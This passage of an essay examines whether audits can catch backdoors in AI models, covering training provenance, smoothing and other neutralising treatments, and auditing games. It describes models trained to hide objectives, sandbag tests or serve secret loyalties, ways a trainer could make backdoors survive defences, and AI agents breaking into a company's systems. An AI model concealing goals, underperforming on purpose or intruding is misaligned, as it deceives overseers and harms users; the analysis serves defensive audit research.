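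By definition, an AAL-1 audit can't rule out a backdoor that the trainer deliberately conceals, and an AAL-2 audit probably can't either. Passing an AAL-1 audit therefore gives the public almost no evidence that a company isn't deliberately hiding something.

Provenance records become central at AAL-3. A rogue engineer would have trouble deceiving auditors who could see every log and question every colleague, but executives who corrupted the monitoring system might still succeed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

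Brundage and colleagues model AAL-4 on the verification of arms control agreements and suggest using it to check whether the United States and China are following shared safety standards. Its methods include surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and taking apart sample chips to look for tampering. Several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers would each check the results.

Two governments have a harder problem than a bank and its contractor, because neither will trust the other's computers or show the other its most valuable models. Choi and colleagues suggest checking transcripts on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The trainer would give the inspectors only fingerprints of its data and weights, and would load the full files only on that cluster. Joint coin-flipping suits this situation because neither government has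 to trust the other's random numbers.

A verified transcript shows how one model was trained, but a government could submit a clean model for inspection and use another that it trained in secret. Inspectors would therefore also need to establish which large computers the country has and what each has been used for, although this has little to do with backdoors.

### Proving who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could use a planted secret honestly, to prove that it trained a model. The trainer hides a vector *z* in the frozen first layer. A verifier can later run the model on *z* and on an input of all zeros, and check that the two outputs are almost identical. Nobody else can efficiently find a vector that passes this check, even with access to all the weights.

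This could help settle whether a company stole a competitor's model. It could also help an investigator trace a harmful model to its maker, if the maker admitted to holding the secret. But it provides no information about the training data, the people who had access to it, or how the model behaves.

The secret *z* that proves a model's origin is also a backdoor key, so a company that proves ownership this way also proves that it can manipulate the model. If it reveals *z* in court, everyone who sees *z* can manipulate the model too. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the company show that it knows *z* without disclosing it. Only the company would then be able to use the backdoor, but the company may be the party an auditor is worried about.

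A regulator would have to choose between this kind of provenance and trusted randomness, because the trainer can't plant *z* if the first layer must come from a seed the trainer doesn't control. Companies could instead prove ownership with a dated public fingerprint of the weights, although this would no longer identify a slightly altered copy.

### Who checks the checker

Every process control relies on tools, and someone could tamper with those tools too. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions for a machine. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiled the login program, it inserted a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations again.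 The attacker could then delete them from the compiler's source code. Reading all the source code would reveal nothing wrong, but every new compiler would still carry the attack.

If an altered library in Snoogle's software swapped the random numbers during training, it would also swap them when an auditor repeated the training with that software. An opponent of audits could argue that process controls only move the problem, since the tools used for each check would need checking too.

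The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a reply to Thompson called diverse double-compiling. The tester takes the suspect compiler's source code, compiles it with an unrelated compiler, and uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler hasn't been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. The unrelated compiler can have other flaws as long as it is free of the same attack.

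Exact retraining applies this idea to models. If a trainer and an auditor use different hardware and software and still get identical weights, an attacker would have had to corrupt both systems in the same way. Nondeterminism matters here too, because if honest runs never match exactly, a small difference doesn't prove tampering.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successor through the synthetic text it writes for training, as Thompson's compiler passed its backdoor to new versions of itself. They cite research in which a model picked up a trait from another model's output even though the text had nothing to do with the trait. This worked only if both models came from the same base model, so a developer could reduce the risk by using synthetic text from an unrelated model, much as Wheeler uses an unrelated compiler.

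The regress can end without a checker that everyone trusts completely. Joint coin-flipping needs only one honest participant, and AAL-4 uses teams with no shared dependencies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an attestable audit on chips from several vendors, so that each user can rely on whichever vendor they trust. Repeating the audit makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes a leak more likely, since a single compromised chip could expose the model.

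An auditor who uses a different type of GPU from the trainer may be less independent than they appear. Srivastava and colleagues got matching results on three types of GPU, but NVIDIA designed all three, so a flaw common to its designs could affect both the trainer and the auditor.

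## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Checks on training come too late for a bank that already has Snoogle's classifier and no trustworthy record of how Snoogle made it. But the bank can still change the classifier, or how it uses the classifier, so that a backdoor would no longer work. This is a second reply to the futility argument, because a regulator could require this treatment for every model from an outside supplier, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir. Washing removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

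The undetectability theorems don't rule out neutralising a backdoor without finding it, because a treatment, unlike a detector, doesn't have to distinguish honest models from backdoored ones. However, after an efficient treatment, nobody without the key can efficiently tell the two kinds of model apart either. The bank therefore can't test whether the treatment removed a backdoor, so it needs a proof that the treatment works whatever Snoogle did.

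Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a simple way to neutralise the signature backdoor. If the model checks for a signature in the last entries of the input, the bank can overwrite those entries with zeros or random values before running the model. This disables the backdoor without revealing whether there was one. But the bank loses whatever information those entries held, and Snoogle could have put the signature somewhere else.

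### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing disturbs the whole input instead. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed it in 2022 for a model *h* that gives a score between −1 and 1. In place of *h*(*x*), the bank uses

*g*(*x*) = the average of *h*(*x* + *t*),

where *t* is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. The bank estimates the average by running the model on many noisy copies of the input. About 740 copies are enough to get within 0.1 of the true average with 95 per cent probability, however many entries the input has.

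A single wrong bit makes a signature invalid, so enough noise will destroy the trigger in nearly every copy. More generally, for any two inputs,

|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)| ≤ (*e*√2 / σ) · ‖*x* − *y*‖.

A trigger that moves the input by much less than σ therefore hardly changes the score. This holds for any *h*, even if Snoogle chose every weight with smoothing in mind. A tiny change in score could still push an application over the approval threshold, however.

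Smoothing also blurs real differences between applicants. If the correct score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and the inputs have *d* entries and are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2*L*σ√*d* to the average error, which can be large. By the first bound, σ has to be about 15 times the size of the trigger to keep the change in score below 0.25. With 10,000 entries, the second bound then guarantees an added error below 0.1 only if the correct score changes by less than about 0.00003 over a distance the size of the trigger.

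Both bounds describe the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter which suggest that several ordinary networks remain accurate after smoothing. The bank can also smooth the classifier itself and measure its accuracy on held-out applications.

### What a trainer can do about smoothing

If Snoogle knows σ, it can plant a backdoor whose triggers are much larger than σ. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an error-correcting code would make the signature backdoor less fragile, because the added redundancy lets the model recover the signature after noise has damaged part of it. Most of the noisy copies then activate the backdoor, so the average gives Snoogle the answer it wants.

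The bank could respond by raising σ, but too large a σ would make the classifier useless on honest applications. Keeping σ secret would help only up to a point, because Snoogle could plan for the largest σ the bank is likely to tolerate. If a regulator wrote σ into a public standard, Snoogle wouldn't have to guess. However, larger triggers are easier to notice by other means. A big change to a form with 30 fields would probably stand out, though a big change to a photograph might not.

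Snoogle can also interfere without using a trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority whose supplier builds a secret blacklist into the model that selects returns for audit. Snoogle could similarly make the classifier refuse one particular person, along with every application that closely resembles theirs. The classifier would then refuse every noisy copy too, so smoothing would not change the decision. This would affect so few applications that the bank's accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal it. This isn't a backdoor in the usual sense, since nobody alters an input, but a bank would want protection from it as well.

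### Getting the answer from other inputs

Smoothing can fail because it queries the model only near the application being assessed, where Snoogle may have corrupted every answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model at random points across the whole range of inputs and use its responses to work out the answer for that application.

The technique, random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong. To add 58 and 67, a user picks a random number, say 31, and has the program calculate 58 + 31 and 67 − 31, then add the results. The answers should be 89, 36 and 25, and 25 is also the correct answer to the original sum. All three steps are right at least 55 per cent of the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most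 common answer soon makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

Suppose the correct credit score is close to a linear function of the application. To score an application *x*\*, the bank picks two random points on a straight line through it. If the points are 4 and 5 units away in the same direction and the model scores them 30 and 35, the score rises by 5 per unit, so the score at *x*\* should be 10. The bank repeats this with new points and takes the median of the estimates.

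The difficult part is choosing the points so that each one, taken by itself, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, at least 98 per cent of pairs chosen this way will contain none of those inputs, whichever 1 per cent Snoogle chose. The bank never submits *x*\* itself, so a signature hidden in *x*\* never reaches the model.

However, extrapolation magnifies small errors. In the example, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions at the two points would shift the result by 0.9. With *d* entries, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20*d*) on nearly all inputs for the treated score to be within δ of a clean one. If there are 100 entries and the bank can accept an error of 10 points, Snoogle's model must be accurate to within 0.005 points. Even then, Snoogle can still move the score within the 10-point margin.

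Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for these kinds of problem:

| What the correct answers are close to | Treatment | Clean labelled data, beyond an accuracy check | What the trainer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Extrapolate from two random points on a line | None | Choose the score within the error margin |
| A linear function plus harmless noise | The same, then subtract an estimate of the trainer's bias | Some | Make scores more variable, but not higher or lower on average |
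| A polynomial of degree *k* | Extrapolate from *k* + 1 points on a line | None | Choose the score within a margin that widens quickly with *k* |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function | Rebuild the whole model | Some | Practically nothing |

The last row concerns inputs made of yes-or-no entries. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether the number of yeses in some group of entries is odd or even. In a Fourier-heavy function, every nonzero weight is substantial. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy.

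If Snoogle's model is accurate enough on average, it must contain all of those parities, and a known algorithm can find them by querying it. The bank then estimates their weights from its own data, which gives a model that doesn't depend on Snoogle's hidden choices. With 1,000 entries and trees ten levels deep, a standard method of learning from examples alone could take on the order of 10^30 steps, while the bank's approach remains efficient. But the approach requires Snoogle's model to be wrong on at most about one input in a million, ignoring constant factors.

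### What the guarantee covers and what the defender needs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a treatment secure if the treated model is essentially the same as one drawn from a clean source that the defender chose without regard to the delivered model. In the Fourier-heavy case, this means that the total variation distance between the two is negligible, so even someone who holds the backdoor key gains practically nothing from using it. The guarantee covers blacklists as well as backdoors, because it applies to any malicious choice among sufficiently accurate models.

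The defender only has to query the model, and doesn't need to see the weights. But the defender does need the following:

- **An accurate model.** The bank can check this with a modest number of labelled examples.
- **A known distribution of inputs.** The proofs assume that inputs are uniform over a known set, which real loan applications are not.
- **Knowledge of the problem.** The bank has to know that the correct answers are close to, say, a linear function. This is an assumption about the world, so Snoogle can't undermine it by designing a clever model, but the guarantee fails if it is wrong.
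- **A treatment that costs less than training.** Otherwise the bank could simply discard Snoogle's model and train its own.

The positive results depend on these assumptions. Christiano and colleagues had shown that no efficient defence works for every circuit of reasonable size, even if the defender can read the circuit. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid that result by restricting the kind of problem the model is meant to solve. They describe their work as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could help with real models. Nobody has shown that recognising a face or answering a question has the kind of structure these proofs require.

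### A little more training

A buyer could instead train the delivered model a little further on clean data, which needs no such assumptions. However, this is not guaranteed to remove backdoors in general. Clean examples never activate the signature backdoor, so gradient descent usually leaves it intact.

If the bank retrained the model from random weights it had generated itself, it would remove anything stored in Snoogle's weights, but it would also be redoing the work it paid Snoogle to do. The evidence for any lesser measure comes from experiments with known backdoors, and the results are uneven. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, note that existing methods for neutralising backdoors in language models without the trigger vary in effectiveness with the model and the attack.

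### Removal in language models

Many recent methods for removing backdoors from language models depend on a detection step. *DUP* (2025) uses a detector to identify poisoned samples, then trains the model to unlearn them. *BackFlush* (2026) aims to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown, but its detection step compares the suspect model with a clean one, which a buyer may not have.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a defence for models that generate text by filling in masked words. The method first identifies the trigger, then uses it to retrain the model on 512 clean prompts. Across 12 combinations of attack and model, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 95 to 1 per cent, and the models lost almost no usefulness. In one test, when an attacker tried to hide the trigger's effect on the model's initial predictions, the backdoor itself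 mostly stopped working. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one way of hiding a backdoor.

Kim and colleagues assume that the defender already knows the trigger. They compare the model's internal values with and without it, find the direction in which they differ, and edit the weights to remove that direction. This had the lowest average attack success of the defences they tested. They also found that the backdoor's direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it carelessly made the model more harmful. Their method preserves the refusal directions, but the side effect shows that treating a language model can do harm, so an auditor would have to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

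These methods could be useful after an incident, when investigators have captured a trigger. One trigger may not be enough if the attacker can make new ones, so the defender may need to learn the rule by which the model recognises them. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that this is possible for an important class of backdoors, those whose rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The model learns the rule by training on those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by repeating the training.

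Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with enough examples when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both failed when learning the rule would have meant solving a hard cryptographic problem. But the defender needs those examples and can't get them by reading the weights. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that a trainer plants through the weights or the random numbers, as Snoogle would. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting or removing a backdoor, and proves nothing about the latter two.

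A theoretical result gives some reason to treat a language model each time someone uses it, rather than once before release. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, construct a task with many valid answers. On this task, a defender who does extra computation after receiving the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The result needs several cryptographic assumptions and concerns adversarial inputs to an artificial task, not planted backdoors. It doesn't provide a treatment for any existing model.

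### What a certificate could say

A regulator who accepted treatment in place of detection would have to certify the treated model and the treatment, not the model Snoogle delivered. For a smoothed loan classifier, the certificate could list the noise level σ, the number of noisy copies, and the accuracy after smoothing. It could also state that, whether or not Snoogle planted a backdoor, no input change below a certain size moves the score by more than 0.25, apart from a small sampling error.

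The certificate would lapse if the bank turned smoothing off to avoid running the classifier 740 times for each application. An auditor would therefore have to check that the bank applies smoothing to every decision, which the auditor can do from the bank's records. If Snoogle later supplied a new version of the classifier, the bound on changes in score would still hold, but the bank would have to measure accuracy again. A certificate based on random self-reduction would also have to include the assumptions made about the inputs and the correct answers.

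For language models, there is no known limit on trigger size that a regulator could use to set the certificate's coverage or decide how much noise to require. Users legitimately submit prompts of almost any length and wording, and researchers have built triggers from single words, sentence structures, writing styles and statistical patterns spread over many words. Adding noise by replacing words at random can also change what the user is asking. A developer could still report how well a treatment removed backdoors that testers had planted, but this would not show the limits of what an unknown trigger could do.

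## What an audit that misses some backdoors is worth

Even good process controls and treatments will leave some backdoors in place, and auditors will pass some of the models that contain them. Step 5 of the futility argument is that an audit requirement with this gap is futile or gives false assurance. An audit is futile if it leaves buyers no better off, and it gives false assurance if they rely on it so heavily that they end up worse off.

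### How far random testing can go

Some hidden behaviour escapes testing without any help from cryptography, simply because it is rare. By Srivastava's formula, a tester who wants a 95 per cent chance (η = 0.05) of hitting a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs (ε = 0.000001) needs

ln(1/0.05) / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million inputs.

A trigger ten times as rare takes ten times as many.

The formula assumes that the tester draws each input at random, without learning from earlier answers. A tester who does learn can't always do much better. Srivastava shows in a preprint that if the triggers are scattered unpredictably among the inputs, *m* queries have at most an *m*ε chance of hitting one, however the tester chooses them. A 95 per cent chance would still take at least 950,000 queries. This is a worst case, and Srivastava doesn't claim that typical trained models behave this way. A tester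 can search for a trigger that has a structure, such as a phrase or a coloured square.

Three million queries can be cheap. Schnabl and colleagues paid $0.12 per 100,000 tokens to run a model with 8 billion parameters on a GPU. At that price, 3 million exchanges of 500 tokens would cost about $1,800. Testing for a one-in-a-billion trigger would cost $1.8 million, and no budget would be enough to find a trigger that requires a valid signature.

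A tester can also hit a trigger without noticing it. Suppose Snoogle's classifier is right 94 per cent of the time and the bank somehow has 3 million applications with known correct answers. The classifier will get about 180,000 of them wrong, and the trigger will account for about three of those. A tester will notice at once if a trigger makes a language model write gibberish, but a wrongly approved loan looks like an ordinary mistake.

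### What auditors find when someone has planted a flaw

Auditors can choose their tests rather than test at random. Researchers measure how well auditors do by planting flaws in models and asking people or AI agents to find them without being told what to look for.

In a 2025 game of this kind, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers. They also trained it to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Access seems to have mattered. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. Training data is outside-the-box material, so this doesn't show that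 the weights alone would have been enough.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and the same people can't play the game again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations on AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

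With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, so it needed only query access. Tools that read or changed the model's internal values did less well. One, meant to make the models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

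Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the suspect model. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A regulator who approved a tool because it worked on the easy models would have badly overestimated how well it worked on the hard ones.

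One of the behaviours had something like a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. Once it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model, because the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. This method couldn't expose Snoogle's signature backdoor, because the classifier doesn't contain the signing key.

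All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would flag a clean model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a team of auditors on five models, three honest and two that concealed their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it had classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues designed the game to represent a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and they caution that one team and five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

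Auditors have also had little success detecting secret loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only query such models detected little even when they knew whom the model served, and nothing or almost nothing when they didn't. An automated monitor that checked the training data did better, flagging poisoned examples even when they were a small share of the data. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade the monitor.

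The longest of these efforts was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. It concentrated on finished models, for organisations in the bank's position. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that two methods of detection emerged:

- Statistical analysis of the weights is fast. It worked best on small models when testers had other models for comparison, and much less well on large ones.
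- Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that would activate a backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

Detection methods that worked on images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods obsolete for large language models. They still recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test models before using them in critical systems, alongside provenance checks, filtering and continuous monitoring. One reason to keep testing is that the searches also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody had planted. A model might learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a weakness, so it is a real defect even if the developer did nothing dishonest.

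Like cryptographic backdoors, the flaws in these exercises were planted deliberately, and the auditor didn't know what to look for. But most of them had no secret key, and none came with a proof that finding it would require solving a hard mathematical problem. An auditor could discover many of them by asking the right question. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant them may leave traces that make them easier to find than faults that arise more diffusely. On the other hand, Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained to deceive may be harder to catch than one that becomes deceptive by accident.

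The success rates are therefore rough evidence of how often auditors would catch ordinary hidden flaws, but not undetectable backdoors.

### What more access, data and computing buy

One remedy for audits that miss too much is to give auditors more resources. Goyal and colleagues measured how much it helps to have access to the model's internals, more queries, and more computing power. They represented computing power by the size of the auditor's own neural network, called a probe, which they trained to carry out three kinds of audit.

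The first kind measured the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. A bank that wants to know whether Snoogle's classifier treats two districts alike should pay for more test applications before it negotiates for the weights.

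Goyal and colleagues tested another audit, designed to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They scored the audit by the chance that it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With access only to the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the audit stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing it had. Access to the unrounded score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to the model's internal layers added about another 0.11 in total.

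The third audit tested whether a language model's reply was a lie, using four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers. It scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Access to more layers added almost nothing, so a developer could limit an auditor to one layer with little loss to the audit.

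These scores held only for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With the most data and the most access, the average score was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new kinds, and more training data often slightly lowered the score on new kinds. An auditor looking for a backdoor usually faces something closer to the second case, because they have no examples of the behaviour they are trying to find.

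Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing together for each purpose of an audit, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. Their evidence for particular amounts is limited, because two of the three experiments used very small classifiers with five input entries, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

When a backdoor is undetectable at the auditor's level of access, more queries or computing power won't make up for the missing access. Goyal and colleagues note that their method could be extended to documents and logs. For a Fourier-features model, evidence of where the random numbers came from would be more useful than any further testing.

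### A thousand models

Suppose developers offer 1,000 models for sale. Fifty have ordinary defects, such as a crude backdoor or a bias against one district, and one other model has an undetectable backdoor. An audit catches 80 per cent of the ordinary defects, misses the undetectable backdoor and raises no false alarms, so it rejects 40 models and passes 960.

| | Before the audit | Among models that pass |
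|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,000 | 960 |
| With an ordinary defect | 50 | 10 |
| With an undetectable backdoor | 1 | 1 |
| Share with either | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Chance of buying the undetectable backdoor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 960 |

A buyer's risk of getting a bad model falls by more than three-quarters. The risk of getting the undetectable backdoor rises very slightly, because the audit removed 40 models that didn't have it. If the developers repaired those 40 models and put them back on sale, that risk would return to 1 in 1,000.

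A catch rate of 80 per cent is generous compared with the results of exercises with planted flaws. If the audit caught 58 per cent of ordinary defects, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, the share of bad models would fall to 2.3 per cent. If it caught 22 per cent, the rate on the hardest models, the share would still be 4.0 per cent. Even at the 80 per cent catch rate, an audit that also rejected 5 per cent of models without ordinary defects would turn away about 47 clean models along with the 40 defective ones, so more than half of the rejections would be mistakes.

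An opponent of audits could object that counting models is misleading, since one undetectable backdoor might do far more harm than an ordinary defect. If each ordinary defect does 1 unit of harm and the backdoor does *H* units, the audit reduces total harm from 50 + *H* to 10 + *H*. When *H* is 1,000, the reduction is less than 4 per cent. But the audit prevents 40 units of harm whatever *H* is, so the backdoor does not make the audit futile.

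The audits might still cost more than they save. At $300,000 each, the low end of the estimate for the most basic AI Assurance Level, 1,000 audits would cost $300 million. To justify that, catching each of the 40 defects would have to prevent $7.5 million of harm on average. This is plausible for a model that millions of people use, but unlikely for one bank's loan classifier. That would be a reasonable argument against some audit mandates, but it is about cost and doesn't depend on any theorem about backdoors.

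### When a certificate makes buyers careless

The objection that audits give false assurance is harder to answer. A buyer who trusts a certificate may drop other safeguards, which may have been the only protection against backdoors the audit missed.

Suppose every buyer of the 1,000 models has a safeguard that prevents half of the harm from any bad model, such as a loan officer who reviews large approvals. Without audits, the total harm is (50 + *H*)/2. With audits, a fraction *f* of buyers see that a model has passed and drop the safeguard, so the total becomes

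(10 + *H*)(1 + *f*) / 2.

The audit leaves buyers worse off as a group if

*f* > 40 / (10 + *H*).

If the backdoor is no more harmful than an ordinary defect, the audit helps even if every buyer drops the safeguard. If the backdoor is 100 times as harmful, the audit does more harm than good once about 36 per cent of buyers drop the safeguard. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, that threshold falls to 4 per cent. A certificate from an audit that catches most ordinary defects could therefore be worse than no certificate, and this is the best case for step 5.

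But the result depends on *f*, which is a fact about buyers that cryptography can't supply. Regulators can also influence it.

They can start by making auditors state what they examined. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. In 2026, for example, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. To decide how much weight to give the findings, readers need to know these limits, not just that the investigation was independent.

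A certificate for Snoogle's classifier could state how many applications the auditor tested it on, that the test provides no evidence about backdoors that require a key, and that a loan officer should still review large approvals. Many buyers will not read this, so a regulator could also make certificates lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose. If one stated assumption were that a loan officer reviews large approvals, a bank that stopped the reviews would lose the certificate.

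Graded assurance helps in a similar way, because a buyer who sees a low grade knows that the auditor has not ruled out deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four levels as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the next level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level would justify dropping safeguards against a dishonest developer. Companies may advertise the pass and leave out the grade, so a rule might have to require them to publish both.

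Liability affects what a careless buyer stands to lose. The bank would have little reason to keep paying the loan officer if a certificate protected it from lawsuits, but as much reason as before if it remained liable for bad decisions. Auditors would have a reason to word certificates narrowly if they could be sued for claims that went beyond their evidence. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, as long as it does not leave a gap in which nobody is liable. They also want governments to settle which AI risks insurers cover. An insurer that has to pay for a failure has reason to ask which safeguards are still in place.

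Finally, an audit can deter developers from planting backdoors, as well as stop some backdoors from reaching buyers. Suppose a backdoor would earn Snoogle $10 million, and exposure would cost it $200 million. Planting the backdoor then loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent. Testing the finished model adds practically nothing to that chance. Interviewing engineers, protecting whistleblowers and checking where the random numbers came from might add enough. Such an audit could miss more than nine out of ten backdoors and still deter a company that reasons this way. It would do much less to deter a foreign government that doesn't expect to pay the penalty.

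### What financial auditors promise

Investors already rely on audits that don't promise to find every fraud. A financial auditor checks samples of a company's transactions and gives an opinion on whether its accounts are materially accurate. Managers who forge documents and agree on a story may deceive a competent auditor. The opinion is still useful to investors who don't treat it as a guarantee, because an audit makes errors and simple frauds less likely.

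The comparison also shows what is wrong with the audit that the futility argument assumes, in which the auditor examines only the finished model. That auditor is in much the same position as an accountant who sees only a company's published accounts. The accountant could check that the figures add up, but a careful fraudster would make sure that they did. Financial auditors therefore look at invoices and contracts, and ask the company's bank how much money it holds. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so secrecy is not a sufficient reason to refuse AI auditors similar access.

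In financial auditing, the company being examined usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop AI companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also want an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

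Such a body would have a harder job with AI than with accounts. When a company claims to have money that it doesn't, someone will often notice eventually, and when the company collapses, investigators can find out what its auditors overlooked. An undetectable backdoor that its owner uses sparingly may never be discovered, so nobody would learn from the failure. The overseers could partly make up for this by sending auditors a mix of clean models and models with planted flaws, without saying which are which, and publishing how many flaws each firm found and how many clean models it wrongly rejected. Buyers would then have a measured catch rate for ordinary defects instead of the 80 per cent assumed for the 1,000 models.
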